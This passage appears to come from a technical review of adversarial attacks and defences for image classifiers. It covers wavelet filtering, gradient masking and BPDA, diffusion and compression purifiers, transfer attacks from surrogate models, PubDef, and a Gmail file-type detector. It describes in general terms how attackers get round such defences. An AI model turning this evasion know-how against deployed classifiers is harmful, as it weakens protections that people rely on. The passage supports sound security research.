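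The filter uses a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a smaller, coarser version and sets of numbers describing the missing detail. DBMA does this twice, so the coarse version contains about a sixteenth of all the numbers. The filter keeps the whole coarse version because attacks change it the least. It keeps only the largest k percent of the detail numbers, which mostly describe strong edges, and sets the rest to zero.

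To choose k, the defender filters the clean and attacked synthetic pictures at every value from 1 to 50 and counts how often the protected model gives a filtered picture the same label as the original. The combined rate rises quickly, then levels off at k = 16 for CIFAR-10, where the filter keeps about a fifth of all the numbers, and at k = 20 for SVHN, the collection of house numbers. This search takes about 100 queries per synthetic picture, on top of those used for copying, whereas the main version of ZO-AE-DS needs 115,200 queries per training picture.

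The filter also removes detail that the model needs, so Nayak and colleagues trained a U-Net, which they call a regenerator, to restore it. Its loss has three parts. The first keeps the surrogate's output for the restored picture close to its output for the original, the second keeps its outputs for the clean and attacked versions close to each other, and the third keeps the pixels close to the original. The second part matters most for robustness, but a network could satisfy it by turning every picture into the same one, and with that part alone, clean accuracy fell to 9.82%, about the same as guessing.

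The gradients for this training come from the defender's surrogate, so the regenerator needs no queries to the protected model.

In the main experiments, the protected model was AlexNet, an early and fairly small image network. The attacker had copied the defended system, including its filter and regenerator, into another AlexNet. The table gives the results against AutoAttack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
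|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.58% | 8.55% | 94.49% | 40.16% |
| Random transformations (SIT) | 51.16% | 26.23% | 68.72% | 47.63% |
| Random pixel distortion (RDG) | 67.58% | 24.01% | 92.68% | 53.79% |
| Wavelet filter only | 77.92% | 21.34% | 94.21% | 51.49% |
| DBMA: filter and regenerator | 73.77% | 40.56% | 90.91% | 66.18% |

On CIFAR-10, DBMA raised robust accuracy by 32 points and lowered clean accuracy by nearly nine. The wavelet filter alone was less robust than either of the older random methods but kept more clean accuracy. The regenerator alone reached 22.40%, so the two parts work much better together than separately. The SVHN budget was 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, which probably helps explain why the undefended model did so much better on SVHN.

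All the attacks in the paper and its supplement are transfer attacks from copied models. The attacker sends queries to train the copy, but no experiment uses a query attack on the defended system. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who can send enough queries to copy the system can also send the far smaller number that a query attack needs. DBMA also contains no randomness, so repeating a query would always give the same answer.

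Copying the whole system is still a fairer test than attacking the bare classifier, as in the DAD experiments, because the copy has usable gradients even if the filter does not. But the result depends on the quality of the copy. DBMA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.63% when the attacker used a half-sized AlexNet and 29.48% when the attacker used ResNet-18, a stronger network. With the AlexNet copy, a copying method that needs only labels lowered robust accuracy from 40.56% to 32.57%. An attacker who combined the label-only method with ResNet-18 might do better still, but Nayak and colleagues do not report that test.

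The supplement also has results for a larger protected model, ResNet-34. DBMA raised its robust accuracy from 27.85% to 56.65% against attacks made using an AlexNet copy of the model, but lowered clean accuracy from 95.66% to 88.40%. When the attacker had a ResNet-18 copy and the defender's surrogate was only an AlexNet, robust accuracy rose from 11.82% to 25.11%. DBMA helps with more than one network, but a defender whose copy is worse than the attacker's can expect much less from it.

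### Why filters look stronger than they are

Gradient masking is a particular risk for filters. If g is the filter and f the classifier, the system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by the derivative of g, so if the derivative of g is useless, the gradient of the whole system is useless too.

Suppose a filter rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Pixels at 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the derivative is zero and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 118 to 121, the filter turns it into 128, and a change of three levels becomes a change of 16. With a budget of eight levels, an attacker can push nearly every pixel across a rounding boundary in one direction or the other. The filter would pass a simple gradient test but might help an attacker who ignored the zero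 derivatives.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gave attackers two standard ways around filters that obscure the gradient. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real filter to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if the filter were a smooth function, often one that leaves the input unchanged. Expectation over transformation is for filters that use random numbers. The attacker runs the filter many times and averages the gradients, which cancels out most of the randomness.

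In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of gradient masking in Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses and restores pictures. With Hyperprior in front of it, a standard ImageNet classifier was 78.73% accurate on clean pictures and 78.84% accurate under a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255. Replacing the attack's gradients with random numbers made almost no difference. An attack computed as if the compression weren't there lowered accuracy to 48.76%. They also trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior, and a BPDA attack using that network's gradients lowered accuracy to 0.98%.

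Simple filters are also vulnerable to an attacker who plans for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters on web-shop pages of the kind an AI agent might visit. When the attacker did not know about the filter, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Attacks designed for each filter lowered accuracy to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively.

BPDA can also fail, so a defence that survives it may still be weak. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), treating the filter as if it did nothing works well for JPEG and simple blurring, because their output stays close to the input. Diffusion purifiers change even a clean picture considerably, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

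Some research still treats gradient masking as a benefit. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a blurring step whose code overwrites values that the software needs to compute gradients, and reports the higher white-box accuracy as an improvement. The overwriting is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who can rewrite the step without it.

### Nine test-time defences measured again

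Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine defences that run an optimisation for each input, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. They gave the attacker full white-box access and designed an attack for each defence. All the tests used CIFAR-10.

| What the defence does | Robust accuracy before re-evaluation | Re-measured | Same model without the defence | Running time |
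|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Takes one correction step guided by a second network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes two altered views of the picture get the same answer | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Corrects values inside the network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the model's confidence in its own answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
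| Pushes the picture away from every class at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Restores natural structure by comparing views | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Changes the picture until a detector rates it clean | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

The defence that corrects values inside the network was tested with a budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255. Its reported result was 50%, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they tried to reproduce it.

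Every defence was weaker than it had seemed, and the last four in the table made already robust models slightly worse. Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine significantly improves on an adversarially trained model, although they still consider the approach promising. The noise-removing defence raised one model's robustness from zero to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better without adding to the running time.

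One reason the original tests failed is that several teams had used AutoAttack on the model without its defence, then transferred the resulting pictures to the defended model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture if it finds no successful change or if the model was already wrong. The underlying models were robust, so most of the "attacked" pictures were unchanged. The differential-equation defence was 60.9% accurate on transferred AutoAttack pictures. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the most harmful change they could find for every picture, whether or not it fooled the undefended model.

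In six DAD++ tests on office photographs, using a detector first trained on CIFAR-10, the share of "attacked" pictures that the detector caught exactly matched the model's clean accuracy (93.57% in one test, 76.00% in another). This is probably because AutoAttack again left the already misclassified pictures unaltered, so there was nothing to detect in them. If so, the detector found essentially every picture that had been changed.

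The defence that raises the model's confidence is especially relevant to an attacker with only black-box access. Apart from rare rounding errors, it never changes the model's decision, so it cannot make the model more robust. It only makes the confidence scores less informative. RayS, a query attack that uses only labels, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries per picture, with or without the defence. The original paper also reports label-only attacks, but accuracy under them was 86.0% with and without the defence, probably because the attacks were badly configured or too short.

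### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers add random noise to a picture to mask the adversarial change, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise and produce a plausible clean picture. This resembles denoised smoothing, but diffusion purifiers don't take a vote over many noisy copies, so they have no certificate of robustness. The only evidence that they are robust comes from testing them against attacks.

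*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested several purifiers in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 95.81% accuracy on clean images and almost no robustness. It compared an attacker who knew only the classifier with one who also knew the purifier. DiffHammer is an attack designed for diffusion purifiers.

| Purifier | Clean | Attacker unaware of purifier | BPDA | DiffHammer | DiffHammer, worst of ten tries |
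|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 71.74% | 40.64% | 17.70% |
| GDMP | 92.41% | 91.48% | 73.23% | 33.78% | 14.90% |
| FlowPure, trained on noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 73.95% | 43.12% | 21.87% |
| FlowPure, trained on attacks | 96.00% | 92.23% | 13.34% | 1.17% | 1.17% |

DiffPure's robust accuracy could therefore be reported as 89%, 72% or 41%, depending on the attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also says that earlier work overestimated the gains from diffusion. It cites an estimate of about 46.84% from an attack that used the full gradients, compared with 75.28% for the best adversarially trained model.

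The last column of the table covers an attacker who submits the same altered picture ten times and needs only one wrong answer. Random defences are vulnerable to this because each run gives the attacker another chance. Some of the errors occur even without an attack. DiffPure classified only 73.69% of unaltered pictures correctly in all ten tries, so 17.70% should be compared with 73.69%, not 89.99%.

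FlowPure replaces diffusion with a network that learns to move a picture step by step from one distribution to another. The version trained on attacks moves attacked pictures directly towards their clean originals. It does not reduce accuracy on clean pictures and performs best of the four against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it has almost no robustness against one who does.

Collaert and colleagues argue that the unaware attacker deserves more attention, because many companies now deploy openly released models and real attackers often have little contact with the system they attack. This argument fits reasonably well for an attacker who downloads a popular model, prepares an attack on it and tries the result elsewhere. It is less convincing for an attacker who can send queries, because a query attack works on the purifier and classifier together, so the attacker does not need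 to know that the purifier exists. Collaert and colleagues leave tests of query attacks to future work, and note that these attacks may need too many queries to be practical.

The purifiers in these experiments had learned from the same dataset as the classifier, which is a further problem for a defender who doesn't have that data. A purifier for another kind of picture would need a diffusion model trained on similar pictures. Even with the right data, purification can make the classifier much less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, DiffPure lowered clean accuracy from 80.73% to 61.65%.

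### Compression purifiers

Compression takes less computation, and a defender can use a general-purpose model that someone else has trained. An early paper argued that JPEG was a very effective defence, but other researchers then bypassed it completely by writing a version of JPEG with usable gradients. In tests by Räber and colleagues, a 400-step attack of this kind with a budget of 4/255 reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0.26%.

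Some newer compression models, designed to produce realistic images, were harder to attack. Ordinary compression models are designed to keep every pixel close to the original, which tends to blur fine texture. Realistic models are also designed to make the output look like a natural photograph. For example, they may lose the exact pattern of leaves on a tree and fill in other plausible leaves. Räber and colleagues suggest that this helps because the invented detail obscures the adversarial change and the output still looks like the pictures the classifier was trained on.

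They tested this with CRDR, a compression model that lets the user set the level of realism. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier that receives CRDR's output, when the attacker has a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the gradients of the whole system.

| CRDR setting | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 16.24% | 8.24% | 7.68% |
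| High realism | 62.02% | 36.10% | 20.84% | 19.22% |

Realism helped at every attack length, and gradient masking does not seem to be the main reason. At this budget, attacks using the true gradients did more damage than attacks using gradients from an imitation network, the reverse of the Hyperprior result. With a budget of 16/255, the 400-step attack cut the high-realism version's accuracy to 1.30%, so the gradients were usable. Räber and colleagues also found that the loss around attacked pictures was about equally bumpy in the two settings. But in both, it was about six times as bumpy as for the classifier alone, so some masking may remain.

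CRDR improves robust accuracy, but only to 19.22%, while the best adversarially trained ImageNet model reaches 62.12% at the same budget. CRDR also reduced accuracy when Räber and colleagues placed it in front of eleven models that were already robust. Its main advantage over diffusion is speed. It processed 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds, while one diffusion purifier took over an hour.

Räber and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. High-realism CRDR kept 59.80% accuracy against that attacker, but this is weak evidence about its accuracy under query attacks, which the main experiments do not include.

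### A filter inside CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures to represent images and text in the same space. It can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training examples for the task. A defender who uses CLIP this way may have no task data, which makes a test-time defence attractive.

*CLIPure* (2025) proposes purifying CLIP's internal representation of a picture, instead of the picture's pixels, through a series of small optimisation steps before CLIP chooses a class. This requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who receives only labels or scores from an API could not use the method.

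An appendix to *CLIPure* describes a flaw in its own white-box test. Attacking the whole defence required gradients through every purification step, but the software had not kept the information needed to compute them. The researchers first blamed the failure on randomness in the method, but the test had masked the defence's real vulnerability. They had run only white-box attacks, and the appendix notes that a black-box attack such as Square Attack, which uses only scores, could have revealed the problem.

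## Defending against an attacker's unseen model

A firm that trained its own image classifier can retrain it, but never sees the surrogate model an attacker uses to create a transfer attack. The firm can train against adversarial examples from models it does have, but it has to guess which of those models resemble the attacker's.

### How a surrogate can differ from its target

The attacker also has to guess what the target model is like. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways the attacker's surrogate model can differ from the target: the source of the training pictures, the network's architecture, and how evenly the training data are split between classes. DUMB stands for "dataset sources, model architecture and balance". Each of the three can match or not, which gives eight cases.

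Alecci and colleagues collected pictures for three tasks (telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women), once from Google and once from Bing. They trained three kinds of network on each collection, with the classes split 50/50, 40/60, 30/70 or 20/80, which made 72 models in all. They then ran seven attacks, using every model as a surrogate against every model for the same task.

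Architecture had the largest effect on whether attacks worked. They worked best when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if the surrogate was trained on images from the other search engine. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost stopped working. Crude edits that need no model, such as placing a black square over part of the image, beat the computed attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly when the architectures were different.

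The effect of the data source is less clear. The study's statistical test compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. The sources differ in both cases, so the test provides little evidence of how much a mismatch weakens an attack. Bing and Google also return fairly similar pictures, so a larger mismatch might weaken attacks more.

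The class balance of the target's training data affected which mistakes an attacker could easily cause. When only 20% of the training pictures showed men, the best attack could always make the target mistake a man for a woman, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data, but making it mistake a woman for a man was extremely difficult. This matters for malware filters, which often learn from few malicious files and many harmless ones, because the attacker wants to disguise the rarer class as the more common one. Defenders can at least control the balance of their own training data.

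A defender should not rely on an unusual architecture for protection. Only one of the seven attacks was designed to transfer, and it did much better than the others. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five detectors of faked faces and found that differences in architecture had a much smaller effect. Projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time when the surrogate and target were the same detector, and 89.8% when their architectures differed.

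### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Early adversarial training on large photographs used one-step attacks to save computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an ImageNet network trained this way and found that a one-step attacker did better without the network's weights than with them. The network's accuracy was 63.7% when the attack was computed on a different, undefended network, compared with 73.4% when it was computed on the network's own weights.

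The cause was gradient masking, which arose because training had left the loss sharply curved around each picture. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient got around this and lowered accuracy to 35.2%.

For each batch of pictures, ensemble adversarial training computes the attack on either the network in training or one of several other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot change the fixed networks' gradients, so it cannot lower the loss by weakening the attacks computed on them. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, these attacks should also resemble what an outside attacker might send.

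Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with attacks generated on three networks kept out of training. Under the worst of 20 such attacks, with a budget of 16/256, an undefended network was 55.6% accurate. The same architecture reached 65.5% with ordinary one-step adversarial training and 73.0% with the ensemble version. Clean accuracy was about 80% for all three. In an experiment with a smaller network, adding a third fixed model gained only 0.6 points. Taking attacks from networks other than the one being trained seems to have mattered more than the variety of those attacks.

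The method has some theoretical support. If a network resists the attacks used in its training, its error on a future attack is bounded, provided that attack is not much stronger on average. That condition soon failed. In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack lowered the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%. The attackers in the original test had used unfamiliar networks but familiar algorithms, whereas a defender has to guess both the attacker's network and the algorithm.

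Serrano and colleagues applied the same idea to their deepfake detectors. They trained the detectors on one collection of videos, with one adversarial picture for every four clean ones, and tested them on that collection and another. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three attack algorithms with a budget of 9/255.

| Attacks used in training | Same architecture | Different architecture | Same architecture, new videos | Different architecture, new videos |
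|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| One algorithm, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| One algorithm, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Three algorithms, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three algorithms, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Training on attacks from several architectures worked very well on familiar videos, where it cut the success rate of attacks built on surrogates with a different architecture from 68.7% to 6.2%. It made almost no difference on the new videos. Some of the errors on those videos probably weren't caused by the attack, since the detectors were already much worse at judging clean pictures from the second collection.

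The rates on familiar videos are also low because the test favoured the defence. The attacker used ordinary versions of the same five architectures that supplied the training attacks, and never computed an attack on a retrained detector. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack algorithm out of training and then used it from a different architecture, it succeeded about 39% of the time.

### An attacker who uses public models

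Defenders can guess the attacker's model more easily if they define the attacker more precisely. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider someone who downloads a public model for the same task, runs a known attack on it and sends the result to the target. This attack takes few resources and little skill, and keeping the target's weights secret does not stop it.

This attacker has white-box access to every public model for the task but can't train or fine-tune a model of their own. They can send the target a few altered inputs but can't run a query attack. The query limit is realistic for a system such as a login check, where a failed attempt may get the attacker caught. For other systems, the defender needs another way to stop query attacks.

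With *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms, the attacker has only *s* × *a* options. The defender knows the same models and algorithms, so Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate model against each of the attacker's options and chooses one of these models to classify each input. A payoff matrix lists the accuracy of each defender's model against each attacker's option. Here is an invented example with two public models, A and B.

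| | Attack prepared on A | Attack prepared on B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's model trained against A | 90% | 50% |
| Defender's model trained against B | 60% | 80% |

A defender who always uses the model trained against A will get 50% accuracy, because the attacker will use B. Always using the other model gives 60%. But if the defender picks at random, using the model trained against A one time in three, accuracy is 70% against either attack. The attacker can also hold the defender to 70% by using A and B equally often. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

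Every game of this kind has an equilibrium that a computer can find efficiently. Sitawarin and colleagues filled in an actual payoff matrix for four public models and one attack algorithm, projected gradient descent. At the equilibrium, the defender's average accuracy was 73.0%.

The defender does better by training one model against all four attacks. The training program then minimises the average over labelled pictures (x, y) of

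L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ × L(f(xᵢ), y),

where L is the loss, f is the model, xᵢ is the picture as altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses that attack. With all four probabilities set to ¼, the model's accuracy against the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. Even the attacker's best choice left it 17 points above the 73.0% of the simpler game. One network can apparently learn to resist all four attacks at once, whereas a random choice among specialists often picks the wrong one.

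No efficient method is known for finding the equilibrium of this larger game. PubDef, the practical defence, therefore weights the attacks by simple rules, such as picking one at random for each training step. The altered pictures do not depend on the weights of the model being trained, so the defender can prepare them once and reuse them. By the paper's estimate, a run of 50 passes over the data takes about half as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, and later runs take even less.

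### Four models to stand for the rest

Training against every public model would be expensive, so the defender needs a small selection. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a source model's training method mattered more than its architecture, and sorted the public models into four groups:

- models with ordinary training
- models with adversarial training under the ℓ∞ norm
- models with adversarial training under the ℓ2 norm
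- models trained to cope with corruptions such as blur and noise

For CIFAR-10, they used one model from each group. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they used three models because they could not find suitable public ones with ℓ2 training.

They then attacked the finished defence from 24 public models with 11 algorithms, a total of 264 combinations. Half of the public models were trained ordinarily and half with some form of robust training. The robust accuracies below are for the most damaging combination. The adversarially trained models are the most robust public ones with the same architecture as PubDef.

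| Dataset | Undefended model, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | PubDef, clean | PubDef, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lost almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than two points on ImageNet, which is unusual for a defence. It also generalised well to attacks it had not trained on. When the test included unseen models and algorithms, its robust accuracy was lower by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

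The gap of nearly 27 points between the two defences on ImageNet probably overstates PubDef's advantage. The adversarially trained model appears to be one of the 24 public models available to the attacker, so it may have faced an attack computed on its own weights, while PubDef's weights stayed secret. The same seems to be true on CIFAR-100. The attacker's public models for CIFAR-10 do not include the comparison model, so the gap of 19.8 points there is better evidence of PubDef's advantage.

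Architecture also affects the comparison. The best ImageNet model of any architecture on RobustBench roughly matches PubDef in clean and robust accuracy, even against attackers who have the RobustBench model's weights. A defender who can use that model does not have to keep its weights secret.

The ImageNet result also depended on tuning. Six ways of weighting the training attacks gave robust accuracies from 57.3% to 63.0%, and the table shows the best. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, Sitawarin and colleagues replaced one of their chosen source models after checking the defence against attacks from all the public models. The models they call unseen therefore had some influence on the defence.

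The choice of source models matters a great deal, as a set of CIFAR-10 experiments shows.

| Source models used in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The chosen four, one per group | 88.6% |
| Without the ordinary model | 83.4% |
| Without the ℓ∞ model | 80.6% |
| Without the ℓ2 model | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption model | 56.9% |
| One random model per group | 77.3% |
| Four random models, groups ignored | 62.9% |

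A defender who picked four models without regard to their groups would do worse on average than with adversarial training, which reached 68.8%. Using more than four models hardly helped. Training against all 24 raised robust accuracy by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

### Why so few models may be enough

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferable changes to a picture lie close to a few directions, although the picture has thousands of dimensions. If so, a model that has learned to resist a few such changes would resist most of the others too.

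When two attacks changed the same CIFAR-10 picture, the average cosine between the directions of their changes was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group and 0.24 within the ℓ2 group. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. For three randomly chosen pictures, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation among the attacks within each group.

These figures are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Each of the two groups contains four models, so there are only 44 attacks per picture, and 44 changes can't span more than 44 dimensions however varied they are. Nearly a quarter of the pairs of changes within a group come from the same model, and those are likely to be similar anyway. Among ordinary models, the average cosine was only 0.04, so shared directions don't readily explain why PubDef resists attacks from them.

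The training results are better evidence for some shared structure. A model trained against only one ℓ2 source was more than 80% accurate under attacks from the ℓ∞ group, but training against an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against the ℓ2 group. The changes that work on ℓ2 models seem to include most of those that work on ℓ∞ models, along with others that don't. This would also explain why leaving out the ℓ2 source did so much more damage.

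### What gets past PubDef

PubDef protects a model only while its weights stay secret. An attacker who has the weights can lower the model's accuracy to 0% by running enough steps of projected gradient descent. A firm that ships its classifier inside a phone app should assume that someone will extract the weights.

Query attacks also work against PubDef. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used confidence scores and 1,000 queries lowered its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. PubDef does much better when the defender also adds random noise to the inputs. PubDef covers only changes limited under the ℓ∞ norm, so it does not cover attacks that rotate a picture or add a sticker.

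An attacker could also train a private surrogate, perhaps with labels bought from annotators or obtained from the target. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that this might get past PubDef. Training the surrogate privately is probably not enough by itself to do so, because one of the 24 CIFAR-10 source models was a network they had trained themselves with ordinary training, and attacks from it were no more successful than the worst case in the table.

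A more serious threat is a surrogate trained with PubDef's own recipe. The public models are available to everyone, so an attacker who knows the method could train a similar defended model, attack it with full access and send the resulting inputs to the real one. None of the 264 attacks uses such a surrogate. Results on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues suggest that this could work, since attacks from a separately trained copy did far more damage than attacks from an ordinary surrogate. A defender can make such copying harder by retraining the model with a secret method.

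### Robust models make better surrogates

Adversarially trained models can help attackers too. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures. It prepared attacks on four small surrogate architectures and tested them on eight large target architectures, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked pictures, so a lower number means a better surrogate.

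| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and the advantage was much larger against the adversarially trained ones. Those targets withstood attacks from ordinary surrogates fairly well, but their accuracy was only about a quarter as high under attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. The same pattern held when attacks were transferred between convolutional and attention-based networks.

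Awad and colleagues think this happens because robust models rely on features that many models share. On a picture of an ostrich, the robust version of one network relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack that damages the animal's shape should therefore fool more models than one that disturbs a texture only one network uses. A few example pictures are weak evidence for this, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that smoother models tend to make better surrogates.

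The size of the effect depends on the test. Awad and colleagues trained their models with a budget of 2/255 and attacked them with 16/255, eight times as much, so 13.16% is weak evidence of how robust the models are within the limit they were trained for. The general finding has some independent support. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that surrogates from the ℓ∞ group gave the strongest transfer attacks, most clearly on CIFAR-100.

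Robust training that doesn't mask a network's gradients leaves them more useful to an attacker. The 2017 experiments by Tramèr and colleagues seem to contradict this, because one-step attacks prepared on adversarially trained networks were weaker than those prepared on ordinary ones, even against undefended targets. But those adversarially trained networks had learned to mask their gradients, which makes a network a poor surrogate.

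A firm that publishes a robust model may therefore make other people's robust models less safe. The risk comes from publishing the weights rather than from adversarial training itself, since a model with secret weights gives attackers no surrogate. Withholding one more general-purpose model would achieve little, because RobustBench already lists so many defended ones. A firm takes a greater risk if it releases a robust model closely related to the one it uses privately, because attackers then have a good surrogate for its private system. Public robust models also help defenders, and PubDef could not work without them. Awad and colleagues recommend measuring both how well a robust model resists attacks and how well attacks prepared on it transfer to other models.

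### Working out the surrogate from a captured picture

A defender who catches an adversarial example might learn something about the model behind it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, which aims to recover information about an attacker's methods and tools from the attack itself. Other researchers have estimated the change an attacker made to a picture, or identified the algorithm that produced it.

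With funding from the programme, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tried to identify the model on which an attack was prepared. They call this model parsing. They built 135 image classifiers by combining five architectures with three options for each of three properties:

- **Kernel size:** the width of the small patches that the network examines, which was 3, 5 or 7 pixels.
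- **Activation function:** the formula that each unit applies to its input, which was ReLU, tanh or ELU.
- **Sparsity:** the share of weights set to zero, which was 0%, 37.5% or 62.5%.

Yao and colleagues attacked these classifiers with seven methods and trained a small network, the parser, to predict the properties of the source model from the attack. The parser can use either the whole altered picture or the change alone. A defender rarely has the original picture to subtract from the altered one, so they also trained a denoising network to estimate the change.

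The table gives the average accuracy across the three properties for CIFAR-10 attacks on one architecture. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Attack | From the altered picture | From the estimated change | From the exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| Projected gradient descent (ℓ∞) | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| Carlini–Wagner, which looks for a very small change | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
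| NES, which estimates gradients through queries | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| Square Attack (ℓ∞), a random search through queries | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |

Attacks computed from gradients reveal a good deal about the source model, especially if the defender can accurately estimate how the attack changed the input. Square Attack never uses the model's gradient, so it reveals very little even when the defender knows the exact change. Attackers also usually reveal less when they keep the change small.

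These results are for a closed set, in which the parser was tested on new photographs but on attacks from the same source models it had trained on. It can output only the options it has learned, so it would still choose one of the three kernel sizes if the attacker's model used a fourth. It also did badly on unfamiliar attack methods unless they resembled the ones in its training, for instance by using the same norm. Training on a mixture of attacks helped with most methods but not with Square Attack. A defender facing an unknown attacker can't be sure that the parser has trained on the attacker's model or method.

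Parsing also works worst on the attacks that transfer best. Yao and colleagues compared 27 versions of one architecture and found that attacks transferred easily between models that differed only in sparsity, and that the parser often confused these models. Attacks from ReLU models transferred less well to models with the other activation functions, and the parser seldom mistook one kind for the other. An attack transfers when the two models have similar gradients, so it contains little information that would distinguish them. Attacks prepared on robust models were also harder to parse, which gives an attacker another reason to use a robust model as a surrogate.

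If parsing succeeds, the defender can switch to a model that differs from the attacker's. Yao and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent at 8/255. Accuracy was 0% when the target had the same properties as the source model. It rose to 10.9% with a different sparsity, 31.2% with a different kernel size, 50.1% with a different activation function and 66.3% with all three changed, while clean accuracy stayed at about 91%. The defender would need alternative models ready and would have to identify the source model correctly. The test also used a basic attack not designed to transfer, so a stronger one would probably do more damage after the switch.

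## A deployed case: file-type detection in Gmail

Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network that identifies a file's type from its contents, to decide how to check attachments for malware. Google has also published Magika, so anyone can download it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Gmail's copy with Google's permission, tried several defences, and helped deploy one of them.

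### How attachments reach a scanner

Gmail handles too many attachments to run every malware scanner on each one. As Nasr and colleagues describe it, the checks have three stages:

1. A fast scan looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. If it finds nothing, one or more file-type detectors, including Magika, identify what kind of file it is.
3. The file goes to a scanner that specialises in that kind, such as PDFs or Windows programs.

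*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a file-type detection model trained on 24 million files of 113 types. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and is about 99% accurate. Older detectors use hand-written rules that fail easily. One standard tool labelled a piece of JavaScript as plain text just because it had spaces around an equals sign. Google reported in the blog post announcing the release (*Magika*, 2024) that replacing its own rules with the model let it send 11% more files to its specialised document scanners.

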